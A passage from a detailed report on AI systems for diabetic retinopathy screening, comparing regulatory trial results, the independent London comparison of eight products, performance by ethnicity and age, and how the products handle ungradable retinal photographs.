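| iPredict-DR | 871 of 922 people | 215 | 85.6% (80.3–89.7) | 91.8% (89.4–93.6) |

Most accounts of IDx-DR quote a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. These are the trial's results, statistically corrected because it recruited extra patients with high blood sugar. The correction makes little difference, but the 81 people missing from the analysis could matter more. The reading centre had no complete grade for 35 of them, and if all 35 had more-than-mild retinopathy, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

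Sources also report different accuracy figures for EyeArt. Retinal Physician gives a sensitivity of 95.5% for the version cleared in 2020, but the FDA's document gives 94.4%. Eyenuk later ran an updated version on the stored photographs, which had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 86.1%. The share of eyes with a result rose from 97.3% to 99.1%, mainly because of a new image-quality check.

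In a separate part of each application, the manufacturer photographed a smaller group repeatedly to check whether each person would get the same result every time. For IDx-DR, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each on two cameras, and only one result for one person differed from the rest. With the handheld AEYE-DS, three operators got the same result for 39 of 41 sets. For iPredict-DR, agreement between operators was 91%, against a target of only 80%. Its manufacturer, iHealthScreen, counted eyes rather than people, which gives more chances to disagree, but a test whose result depends on who is holding the camera will also be wrong more often.

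### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table's figures are not a sound basis for ranking the products by how much disease they find, even though the trials look alike. EyeArt has the highest detection figure and iPredict-DR the lowest.

EyeArt's sensitivity of 94.4% and specificity of 86.3% are calculated per eye. Its sensitivity per person would probably be higher, because a patient with disease in both eyes is still referred if the software detects it in only one. Its specificity per person would probably be lower, because a false alarm in one eye is enough to wrongly refer someone with two healthy eyes.

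The mix of patients matters at least as much. IDx-DR flagged everyone in its trial at ETDRS level 43 or above, and so did AEYE-DS in both handheld trials. Almost all of IDx-DR's 25 misses must therefore have been at level 35, the mildest level that counts as disease in these trials. A trial that happens to recruit fewer people at level 35 will produce a higher sensitivity from exactly the same software. (Most of those 25 people would also have been graded R1 in England, where the advice is to come back in a year. IDx-DR gave them the same advice.)

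When the reading centre could not grade a patient's detailed photographs, iHealthScreen counted the patient as diseased unless the software also found the photographs inadequate. A "not detected" result for such a patient therefore counted as a miss. The other makers left these patients out of their headline figures. The definition of disease can also change the results. When AEYE Health added swelling visible only on OCT to the reference standard in its second handheld trial, sensitivity fell from 93% to 90%.

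The companies also defined success differently. IDx set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Its results exceeded both, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to about 82%. AEYE Health required the lower end of each interval to exceed its goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. Those goals match the lower ends of IDx-DR's intervals, rounded to whole numbers.

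Finally, some of the trials were small. Each handheld trial included only around 40 people with the disease, about 12% of participants, so one more missed case would lower sensitivity by more than two percentage points. When the handheld version won clearance, AEYE Health described its trials as large and its efficacy as "best-in-class" (Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*). But with confidence intervals for sensitivity that run from 79% to 97%, the product could be the best on the market or the worst. Ranking the products requires testing them on the same photographs, which independent researchers have done for several.

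### Europe's certified systems

The European CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis generally also needs approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority designates to examine the technical and clinical evidence. The regulation requires clinical evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards, but it sets no minimum sensitivity for retinopathy. Manufacturers of this kind of software don't have to publish trial summaries like those in the US.

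In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union*, Grzybowski and Jin (2026) counted 13 certified systems on the market in October 2025. Only two of them, IDx-DR and EyeArt, are also authorised in the United States. The others are Airdoc-Eye DR, Aireen DR, LuxIA, Mona DR, OphthAI, Remidio Medios AI, RetCAD, RetinoScan, Retmarker DR, SELENA+ and Vistel. Most of the 13 use deep learning, and many check image quality automatically.

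The evidence for these products is uneven. Several have been tested in prospective studies, in which researchers recruit patients and then test the software, or in studies at more than one centre. Others have been tested mainly on old photographs. Reported accuracy for referable retinopathy broadly met regulators' expectations, but study designs differed so much that Grzybowski and Jin did not rank the products. Fewer studies reported results for sight-threatening disease, where performance averaged only about 80%. The reviewers attribute this largely to the use of flat photographs without OCT. That explanation is convincing for missed macular swelling, but much less so for missed new vessels, which a photograph can show directly.

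They also found little evidence on how the systems fit into a clinic's work or how manufacturers monitor them after sale. A buyer would want both kinds of evidence, given how many patients RetCAD, one of the 13, missed at the German hospital on its manufacturer's own setting.

A certificate allows the software to be sold, but whether it may work alone is a separate decision. The 13 systems include both autonomous and "semi-autonomous" ones. EyeArt can issue a result by itself in an American clinic, while England's screening programme still has people grade every set of images, even though EyeArt is available there.

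Singapore has gone further than most European countries by using SELENA+ nationally. According to Retinal Physician, it uses the system for semi-automated triage, with people still involved. India's Remidio and China's Airdoc and Vistel are also on the European list. Google's system, developed from the network that Gulshan and colleagues described in 2016, is one of the most studied in the field, but it is neither on that list nor among the four American products. In a prospective study at several Thai screening sites, it gave results while patients waited and performed as well as retina specialists.

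### Where the products are heading

Manufacturers are trying to make the test quicker and easier to give outside an eye clinic. IDx trained its trial operators for four hours, while iHealthScreen specifies at most half an hour of training. EyeArt's 2023 version gives feedback on image quality while the operator is still taking photographs, and lets the operator save a visit and resume it after drops have widened the pupils.

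AEYE Health has also cut the number of photographs. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, the company tested its tabletop system with one photograph per eye and with two. Adding the second photograph detected one more of the 57 people with disease but caused 11 more false alarms, which put specificity below the goal. The FDA still cleared both options. One photograph seems the better choice for this software, but 57 patients are too few to show how much omitting the second view might reduce detection of rarer cases, such as new vessels near the optic disc.

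The handheld camera is the larger change, because staff can take it to a patient who can't easily sit at a tabletop machine. About 90% of participants in the two trials needed no drops, and 99% got a result. AEYE Health announced in September 2026 that a peer-reviewed journal had published its trials (AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026)). All four American products send the photographs to a remote server, so a mobile clinic needs an internet connection even with a handheld camera. Remidio's Indian system can run on the smartphone attached to its camera, which suits places where the connection is poor.

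Manufacturers also want to find more diseases in the same photographs. Some of the 13 European systems already report several eye diseases, but none of the four products has an American label that covers more than one. iHealthScreen (2021) reported a European certificate for iPredict that covered diabetic retinopathy, suspected glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of central sight loss in older people. The company said then that it was working on FDA clearance for all three. Five years later, the FDA has cleared iPredict for diabetic retinopathy only, and Grzybowski and Jin's European list does not include it. PharmaShots reports that the company is still developing the other two uses, along with hypertensive retinopathy and heart disease risk.

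Heart disease may nonetheless be the first addition to reach American clinics, through a different company. In November 2026 the FDA cleared Mediwhale's Dr Noon CVD, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from retinal photographs, according to *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026). It works with the kind of camera clinics already use for diabetic screening, so one visit could in principle cover both. However, it is a separate product with its own clearance, and it predicts future risk, whereas the retinopathy systems report disease that is already visible.

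## How accurate are the products when outsiders test them side by side?

Independent researchers ran eight certified products on the same photographs from north-east London. The products flagged between 83.7% and 98.7% of referable retinopathy, and at least 95.8% of proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage. They varied far more in the share of all screening visits they flagged, from 23% to 74%, which people would still have had to grade. Most of that variation came from eyes with mild disease or none.

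*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports each product's results by name, which makes the comparison unusually useful to a buyer. The NHS, the Health Foundation and the Wellcome Trust funded the study, and the research team had no commercial interest in any of the products.

### How the London comparison worked

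The team invited 25 companies whose products had, or might have, the relevant European certificate, and eight took part. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Each company packaged its software to run on a secure NHS server with no internet connection, then tested it on 1,000 old screening visits to confirm that it gave the same answers there as on the company's own computers. Getting from invitation to a working installation took 96 to 460 days.

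The real test covered 202,886 consecutive visits in 2021 and 2022, with 1.2 million photographs of 126,365 people. The researchers left in blurred photographs, repeats, and pictures of eyelids and hands that staff had taken to record other problems or check a camera. The software had no access to the human grades. The fastest product processed all the visits in 13.5 hours. The slowest took 105 days, which is still only 45 seconds per visit.

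The reference standard was the programme's own final grade for the worse eye, which was complete for 201,438 visits. The researchers counted a result as positive if the product reported any retinopathy, could not assess the photographs or failed to run. This rule suits triage, which is how they intended the software to be used.

### Results for the eight products

| Product (maker) | Referable disease flagged (sensitivity) | Visits without referable disease flagged | All visits flagged (screen-positive rate) | Flagged visits with referable disease |
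|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC (NEC Software Solutions) | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 16.9% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 (Eyenuk) | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% | 26.1% |
| EyeCheckup AI (EyeCheckup) | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% | 18.5% |
| OphtAI 2.3 (Evolucare) | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| DRISTi 2.0 (Artelus) | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 22.1% |
| Remidio (Remidio) | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% | 39.4% |
| MONA (MONA.health) | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% | 47.0% |
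| Retmarker (Retmarker) | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |

(Only the screen-positive rate includes the 5,622 visits whose photographs human graders found ungradable.)

Some of these differences come from where each company set its threshold. MONA flags little and misses more disease, while NEC does the opposite. But thresholds can't explain all of the differences. EyeArt found more referable disease than EyeCheckup AI or DRISTi and raised fewer false alarms. MONA beat Retmarker on both measures, though only narrowly on sensitivity. A service choosing among these eight products at these settings would have little reason to pick one that another beats on both measures.

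Six of the eight products have a second, stricter setting designed for more severe disease. Rudnicka and colleagues report that this setting gave fewer false alarms but missed more referable disease, although some products still caught most pre-proliferative and proliferative cases.

### Two products in counts

NEC and MONA are at opposite extremes in the workload they would leave for human graders. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of visits at each grade gives roughly how many visits each product would have sent to a human grader.

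| Final human grade | Visits | Flagged by NEC | Flagged by MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy (R0M0) | 131,669 | 80,800 | 5,700 |
| Background retinopathy only (R1M0) | 39,668 | 38,300 | 17,500 |
| Referable (M1, R2 or R3) | 24,479 | 24,200 | 20,600 |
| Ungradable | 5,622 | 4,700 | 2,000 |
| All visits | 201,438 | 147,957 | 45,860 |

NEC missed about 320 referable cases and MONA about 3,870. Using NEC instead of MONA would have caught 3,550 more cases, but people would have had to grade 102,000 more visits, or about 29 for each extra case. Most of the extra cases were not serious, which makes the added grading harder to justify. About 3,740 of the people MONA missed had background retinopathy and signs of maculopathy (R1M1). Around 125 had pre-proliferative or proliferative disease, compared with about 18 of those NEC missed. Counting only these more advanced cases, NEC would have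 required roughly 950 more gradings for each extra case found.

Some people with R1M1 have swelling that needs injections, but many don't need hospital treatment. The 3,740 missed cases of R1M1 therefore matter, but they don't mean that 3,740 people would lose their sight.

EyeArt's results weaken the case for NEC, because EyeArt missed only about 120 more referable cases, almost all of them R1M1, and flagged 50,000 fewer visits.

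The researchers estimate that the products could reduce human grading by 26% to 77%, which is the share of visits each product did not flag. The 2024 proposal for England replaces only the primary graders, so the saving would not be shared evenly among staff. Going by the final grades, secondary graders in this programme would have read about 75,000 of the visits under the present system. Under the proposal, they would read about 61,000 with MONA, 108,000 with EyeArt and 153,000 with NEC, including the 10% sample of negatives. Total grading would fall with all three products because the 201,000 first readings would no longer be needed, but NEC would roughly double the work of the secondary graders, who are more experienced.

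### Many of the false alarms have real disease

The false alarms in the results table include people with background retinopathy, which falls below the English referral threshold. These people make up about three-quarters of MONA's false alarms, about half of EyeArt's and about a third of NEC's.

| Product | No retinopathy (R0M0) | Background (R1M0) | Background with maculopathy (R1M1) | Pre-proliferative (R2) | Proliferative (R3) |
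|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 61.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| EyeArt | 26.4% | 84.5% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 50.6% | 91.9% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| OphtAI | 13.2% | 66.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 60.8% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 54.3% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| MONA | 4.3% | 44.1% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 46.1% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% |

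(Each figure is the share of visits at that grade that the product flagged.)

The first column is the better guide to outright error because it covers only people in whom the programme found no retinopathy. The share of them flagged still ranges from 4.3% to 61.4%, depending on the product. A product that flags six in ten of these people can still be used for triage, though with little benefit. It could not work autonomously at that setting, because each flag would lead to an appointment with an eye specialist.

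Sensitivity varies much less between products in the R2 and R3 columns. Most of the spread in the headline figures comes from R1M1, where sensitivity ranges from 79.5% to 98.3%, because R1M1 made up 76% of all referable cases.

### Are the products as good as the graders they would replace?

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did as well as or better than primary graders at finding pre-proliferative (R2) and proliferative (R3) disease. The primary graders classed 95.4% of the R2 cases and 95.8% of the R3 cases as referable, and every product flagged at least as large a share of each.

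This comparison favours the software, because a product got credit for reporting any retinopathy, while a grader had to call the case referable. In the English pathway, a primary grader who marks a proliferative case as background retinopathy still sends it to a secondary grader, who can correct the mistake. It is therefore fairer to count how often primary graders recorded any retinopathy, which the paper puts at 99.4% of R2 cases and 98.4% of R3 cases. By that measure, only NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup AI beat the graders on R2, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi did on R3. OphtAI's 95.8% on R3 matched the graders in the original comparison but is 2.6 points below them in this one.

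In the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review, primary graders scored 94.6% for referable disease as a whole. Three of the eight products (NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup AI) matched or exceeded that.

England also has a minimum standard for human graders of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease. Remidio is the only one of the eight products that meets both minimums, although it found less referable disease than the graders did. The specificity minimum protects hospitals from unnecessary referrals. It matters less for triage, because people re-read every flagged set of images before any patient goes to hospital.

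### Ethnicity and age

North-east London was a good place to test fairness because 32% of the visits were by White people, 17% by Black people and 39% by South Asian people, and the area is among the most deprived in the country.

Fajtl and colleagues chose the size of the study so that they could measure detection of proliferative disease, which is rare, about equally precisely in each ethnic group. With 100,000 visits, they expected only 100 to 150 proliferative cases among Black patients, and the lower ends of the groups' confidence intervals could have differed by up to five percentage points because of case numbers alone. With 200,000 visits, that difference would shrink to about one point.

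| Product | White | Black | South Asian | Under 30 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 93.7% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 97.3% | 85.2% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 79.4% | 88.9% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 82.2% |
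| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 89.8% | 81.9% |

(Sensitivity for referable disease, leaving out ungradable visits.)

The paper describes performance as equitable, which is accurate for serious disease but too generous for how well DRISTi and Retmarker detect referable disease overall. Within each product, sensitivity for R2 and R3 usually varied by less than two points between ethnic groups, and the paper reports no systematic differences by sex or deprivation. But DRISTi and Retmarker were each about seven points less sensitive to referable disease in Black patients than in White patients. Both met England's 85% standard in White patients but not in Black patients.

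DRISTi and Retmarker also raised more false alarms among White people. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 54.4% of White people and 37.8% of Black people. When a product flags one group more often whether or not its members have the disease, the most likely explanation is that it tends to give that group higher scores, so using the same threshold for everyone produces different error rates. That would be easier to fix than a failure to detect lesions in darker retinas, but the published figures don't show which problem is responsible.

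EyeArt has the opposite pattern. Its sensitivity was nearly the same across groups, but it flagged 48.1% of Black people without referable disease, compared with 35.8% of White people. In triage, graders have to check these false positives. If the software worked alone at this setting, Black patients would be sent to a specialist unnecessarily more often than White patients.

Age made a bigger difference than ethnicity for most products. MONA found 90.2% of referable disease in people under 30 and 76.2% in people of 75 and over. DRISTi was the exception, with its lowest sensitivity in the young. It also flagged 66.4% of the over-75s who had no referable disease. Human graders also did worse with older eyes, classing all the active proliferative cases in people under 30 as referable but only 88.5% of those in the oldest group. Cataracts and small pupils, which spoil photographs, are probably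 the reason. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that services may need software adjusted for age.

### What happened to the missed cases

The researchers looked at the 18,887 referable cases in people who still had good eyesight and checked where the programme had sent those the software would have missed. Depending on the product, the software would have missed five to 24 people whom the programme had referred urgently to an eye hospital for retinopathy, and six to 56 whom it had referred less urgently. Most of the other people missed had gone to a local imaging clinic for more photographs within one to six months.

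Rudnicka and colleagues report the missed urgent cases as 0.03% to 0.13% of all 18,887 referable cases. Most of those cases were not urgent, so the percentage of urgent cases missed, which is the figure a patient would want, must be higher.

North-east London carried out about 100,000 screening visits a year, roughly a tenth of England's total in 2020/21. If the whole country resembled it, the five to 24 urgent cases missed over two years would become about 25 to 120 a year nationally, before subtracting any caught by re-reading a sample of the negatives. Some of those people would bleed before their next appointment, though others would come to no harm. Primary graders also miss urgent cases, so switching to software would not add this many.

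### Weak points in the design

Seventeen of the 25 invited companies did not take part. They include the makers of IDx-DR, iPredict, SELENA+ and RetCAD, as well as Google and the owner of Scotland's software. Of the four products authorised for autonomous use in the United States, only EyeArt was tested. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have feared a poor result, and that those who joined may have built their software on similar populations. The eight that took part are therefore probably better than eight chosen at random. NEC also makes the database in which this programme stores its photographs, although the researchers state that no company had used the programme's images to develop its product.

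All the photographs came from one programme. To show that its graders were typical, the team compared them with those of south-east London on 5,773 visits with active proliferative disease. Primary graders classed 96.3% as referable in one programme and 96.7% in the other. The similar rates are reassuring about the graders, but nobody tested the eight products on the south-east London photographs. The test photographs also included people already under closer surveillance, so disease was more common than in routine screening alone. In routine screening, a smaller share of flagged visits would have referable disease.

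The most serious difficulty is the reference standard. Most image sets that a primary grader marks as normal get no second look, so that grade is final. If the grader missed something that the software detected, the study scored the grader as right and the software as wrong. According to the UK National Screening Committee's review, the study may therefore underestimate the software and overestimate the graders. The size of the effect is unknown, but Rudnicka and colleagues cite evidence that human graders miss 11% of background retinopathy and 2% to 4% of referable disease.

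The study also has a bias in the opposite direction. If the grader and the software both missed the same lesion, the study counted both as correct, so the true sensitivity of both could be lower than the published figures.

Finally, the software ran on stored photographs, and its results weren't passed on to anyone. The study therefore doesn't show whether secondary graders would stay alert if most of the image sets they reviewed were false alarms, as they would be with all eight products. A Scottish test suggests that graders can remove most of the false alarms, though they can't find cases that the software never passes on to them. Fleming and colleagues tested iGradingM again in 2024, on 743 images that included many difficult ones. According to the British review, the software alone had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 61.9% for any retinopathy. After human graders read the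 images it flagged, specificity rose to 90.0% and sensitivity was almost unchanged at 92.8%.

### Earlier and smaller comparisons

In the best-known earlier study, Aaron Lee of the University of Washington and colleagues tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 US veterans. HealthDay (2021) reported sensitivities from 51.0% to 85.9%. Experts regraded 7,379 of the photographs to allow a fairer comparison with the original human graders. On these photographs, one algorithm found only 74.4% of proliferative disease, while the human graders had found all of it.

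No product in the London study did nearly as badly on proliferative disease. Better software is one possible reason. Another is that the London programme routinely widened pupils with drops and the Seattle clinic did not. Eyenuk, Retmarker and the maker of OphtAI took part in both studies, but their progress can't be measured because Lee's team published the results under letters instead of names. This also made the study of little use to buyers, who couldn't tell which products were the poor ones.

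The British review sets several single-country studies beside these two. Each compared software with human readers of photographs.

| Study | Product | Disease counted | Software: sensitivity, specificity | Human readers: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, US | "Algorithm G" | Any retinopathy | 80.5%, 81.3% | 82.2%, 84.4% |
| Nissen, Denmark | RetinaLyze, one red lesion or more | Any retinopathy | 96.8%, 51.7% | 87.0%, 85.3% |
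| Nissen, Denmark | RetinaLyze, three red lesions or more | Any retinopathy | 84.9%, 89.9% | 87.0%, 85.3% |
| Sin, Czech Republic | Aireen | Any retinopathy | 92.1%, 90.7% | 82.9%, 81.2% |
| Dow, US | IDx-DR | More-than-mild | 95.5%, 60.3% | 69.6%, 97.0% |
| Poschkamp, Germany | IDx-DR | More-than-mild | 90.2%, 83.0% | 78.2%, 99.4% |

Aireen's result is the most impressive, since the human readers in that row are retina specialists. Sin's team (2025) also tested general ophthalmologists, who did no better overall. But the reference standard was partly based on Aireen's own results. When Aireen, the specialists and the general ophthalmologists all agreed, as they did for 734 of 1,154 patients, the researchers took the shared answer as correct. An expert committee decided the other 420 cases. It disagreed with Aireen in 102 of them, fewer than with the specialists (211) or the general ophthalmologists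 (233). This method couldn't detect errors that all three shared, and one of the researchers had received fees from a company that sells such software.

In Denmark, Nissen's team (2023) found that RetinaLyze could beat the routine graders on either sensitivity or specificity, depending on how many red lesions it required for a positive result. The three-lesion rule gives the better balance, but nobody had specified it in advance, so it still needs testing on new photographs.

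Dow's study (2023) has a problem that affects almost every test of software already in use. IDx-DR screened patients at primary care clinics around San Francisco, and the study compared its results with an eye doctor's examination. Most people with a negative result had no reason to have that examination, and only 80 of the 1,222 patients had both a software result and an eye examination. The figures therefore leave out most of the people the software cleared. Omitting those it wrongly cleared inflates sensitivity, and omitting those it rightly cleared deflates specificity, so neither figure is good evidence of IDx-DR's accuracy. The 95.5% sensitivity also comes from only 22 people, 21 of whom the software identified.

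The German hospital study by Poschkamp and colleagues, which tested RetCAD's thresholds, avoided this because ophthalmologists examined people regardless of what the software reported. That makes it the better outside test of IDx-DR. In the company's trial, IDx-DR flagged everyone with pre-proliferative disease or worse. In the German study, it missed about five of 78 people with *severe* pre-proliferative disease or worse, and it could not analyse the photographs of another 438 patients. Still, an ophthalmologist reading the photographs did worse, finding 77.1% of the severe cases that could be assessed, and RetCAD at its manufacturer's setting found 62.9%.

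Across all seven studies in the British review, the software's sensitivity was higher than that of human readers in ten comparisons, similar in six and lower in nine. Its specificity was lower in 12 of the 17 comparisons that measured it.

### What very small studies can add

A pilot in Oslo tested an older version of EyeArt on 247 eyes of 128 people. Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, report a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 83.0% for referable disease. Their confidence interval for sensitivity, 85.9% to 93.4%, is much too narrow. It is consistent with a calculation based on all 247 eyes, but only the eyes with referable disease count towards sensitivity. There were about 29 of these, and EyeArt detected 26. A standard exact interval for 26 out of 29 is about 73% to 98%.

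None of the participants had proliferative disease, so the pilot did not measure accuracy on the cases that matter most. One of the two cameras had not been validated for use with EyeArt. The researchers had to crop its wide photographs to fit, and they think this may have lowered specificity. One of the researchers works for Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt.

Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested Remidio's smartphone system on general outpatients in Monrovia, Liberia. The system detected ten of the 11 people with referable retinopathy (90.9%, confidence interval 58.7% to 100%). The researchers had calculated beforehand that they needed 139 people with the condition.

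The specificity of 99.7% looks far better than the 80.9% that Remidio's software achieved in London, but the patients were quite different. Only 52 of the 1,198 patients in the Liberian analysis had known diabetes, and hardly any of the others could have had the background retinopathy that accounted for most of Remidio's false alarms in London. The analysis also excluded everyone whose eye photographs were too poor to grade. The study does show that the system can run offline in a busy public hospital and pick out people who didn't know they were diabetic. Three of the patients with signs of retinopathy learned from a follow-up blood test that they had diabetes.

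A small local test can still help a service choose a product. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes one in northern India, where researchers invited five companies to have their software tested on 250 people with diabetes, using the low-cost cameras that public clinics there can afford. They then installed the better performer at a community health centre in Punjab. A test this small could easily rank two similar products in the wrong order, but it should show if a product fails on the local cameras. The much larger London study could not show that for a clinic in Punjab, because it used approved cameras and widened the patients' pupils.

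## What happens when the photograph is poor?

Even in north-east London, where screening staff widen patients' pupils with eye drops, human graders found the photographs from 2.8% of visits ungradable (5,622 of 201,438). The share is often much higher in clinics that don't use the drops, reaching nearly 30% in some places.

Software can reject a poor photograph that a person could have read, which sends someone to a specialist needlessly, or pass an unreadable one as clear of disease, which can leave disease undetected. Products differ widely in how often they make the second error. Of the 5,622 ungradable London visits, EyeArt would have passed roughly 220 as clear and MONA roughly 3,600.

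### What spoils a photograph

A retinal camera lights and photographs the back of the eye through the pupil. A small pupil lets in too little light and leaves dark areas in the picture. A cataract, which is a clouding of the lens, scatters the light and blurs the picture. Patients also blink or look the wrong way, and operators misjudge the focus or miss the macula or the optic disc. The flash makes the next photograph harder to take because it shrinks the pupils.

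Poor photographs come disproportionately from people whose eyes need checking. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of an American screening programme, reports that small pupils and cloudy lenses become more common with age and years of diabetes. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, people with ungradable photographs had an average age of 72. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that people with ungradable images were older and more deprived, had more illnesses and were more likely to take insulin.

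The share of unusable photographs varies widely, even among those taken without pupil-dilating drops. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a grader could not read 29.4% of the images from a handheld camera, and 69% of the eyes in those unreadable images had a cloudy lens. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports only four unusable photographs out of 1,996 in Retisalud, a Spanish screening programme.

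| Setting | Pupils | Ungradable | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retisalud, Spain | No drops | 0.2% of photographs | Ophthalmologists and EyeArt |
| North-east London | Drops as routine | 2.8% of visits | Graders |
| Health centre in Punjab, India | No drops, dark room | 7.3% of eyes | Graders |
| Scotland, newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes | Drops only if needed | 7.6% of people | Graders |
| General practices in Denmark | No drops | 18.6% of photographs | Image-quality specialists |
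| Diabetes hospital in Germany | No drops | 25.5% of patients | IDx-DR |
| Hospital outpatients in Liberia, handheld camera | No drops | 26.7% of photographs | Graders |
| Medical clinic, handheld camera | No drops | 29.4% of images | Physician grader |

The units differ, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Retisalud used the same model of Topcon camera that the German hospital used for nearly all its patients, yet Retisalud's failure rate was 0.2% and the hospital's was 25.5%. The patients, the lighting and the staff must therefore matter a great deal too.

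### Rejecting photographs that people could use

Google's deployment in Thailand is the best-known example of software rejecting too many photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which limited how many people a clinic could screen in a day.

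At first, a rejected photograph meant an automatic referral to an ophthalmologist. Beede (2020) acknowledged in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that this could mean unnecessary travel, lost work and worry for patients. Google's team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings supported by the model worldwide.

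Poor photographs can cause more referrals than the disease does. *Diabetic retinopathy screening with automated retinal image analysis* describes 180 patients at a primary care clinic in a low-income urban area of the United States. The software reported disease in about 22% of them and gave an inconclusive result for 29.4%. Both results led to a referral.

It is hard to say how many of these rejections were mistakes, because people disagree about which photographs are readable. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, one grader called 105 images ungradable, but the other two could read 46 and 34 of them.

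### What eight products did with the ungradable London visits

Rudnicka and colleagues do not report how often each product flagged the visits that people found ungradable, but this can be estimated from two detection rates they give for each product. The first covers the 24,479 visits with referable disease, and the second adds the 5,622 ungradable visits, for a total of 30,101.

MONA flagged 75.2% of the referable and ungradable visits combined, or about 22,636 visits. It flagged 84.2% of the referable visits alone, or about 20,611. The difference of 2,025 is the number of ungradable visits it flagged, or 36% of the 5,622 ungradable visits. The table repeats this calculation for the other products. Rounding in the published percentages could move each estimate by about half a percentage point.

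| Product | Referable visits flagged | Referable and ungradable visits flagged | Ungradable visits flagged (estimate) | Ungradable visits passed as clear (estimate) | Gradable visits flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96% | 220 | 47% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 84% | 920 | 73% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 92.3% | 77% | 1,290 | 65% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 65% | 1,980 | 49% |
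| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 56% | 2,470 | 34% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 56% | 2,480 | 32% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 51% | 2,750 | 28% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 36% | 3,600 | 22% |

A product can flag many ungradable visits without detecting poor photographs, because a report of disease also counted as a flag. NEC flagged 84% of the ungradable visits but also 73% of the readable ones, so it may just be flagging most visits regardless of image quality. EyeArt flagged 96% of the ungradable visits and 47% of the readable ones, which is much better evidence of a working quality check.

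Some of MONA's 3,600 clear results will have been correct, since software may sometimes read a photograph that a person can't, and some of these visits probably included one readable eye. But nobody compared the results with an examination of the patients, so there is no reason to assume they were right. If proliferative retinopathy was only as common in this group as in the readable visits (1.0%), about 36 of the 3,600 had it. Those missed cases would add to the roughly 63 that MONA missed in readable photographs, and its headline sensitivity does not include them.

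Ungradable photographs affect older patients most. Including the ungradable visits lowers MONA's detection rate from 90.2% to 87.4% in people under 30, but from 76.2% to 59.1% in those aged 75 and over. EyeArt's rate in the oldest group falls only from 97.5% to 96.8%.

### Quality checks that accept almost everything

Two trials outside eye clinics show the same problem more directly. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable at the health centre in Punjab, and 21 of the 50 had cataracts. The software rejected only four, none of them with a cataract. The specificity of its quality check, meaning the share of unreadable eyes it caught, was therefore 8%. Given the graders' findings, the software's acceptance of 99.5% of eyes looks more like a fault than the strength the paper presents it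 as.

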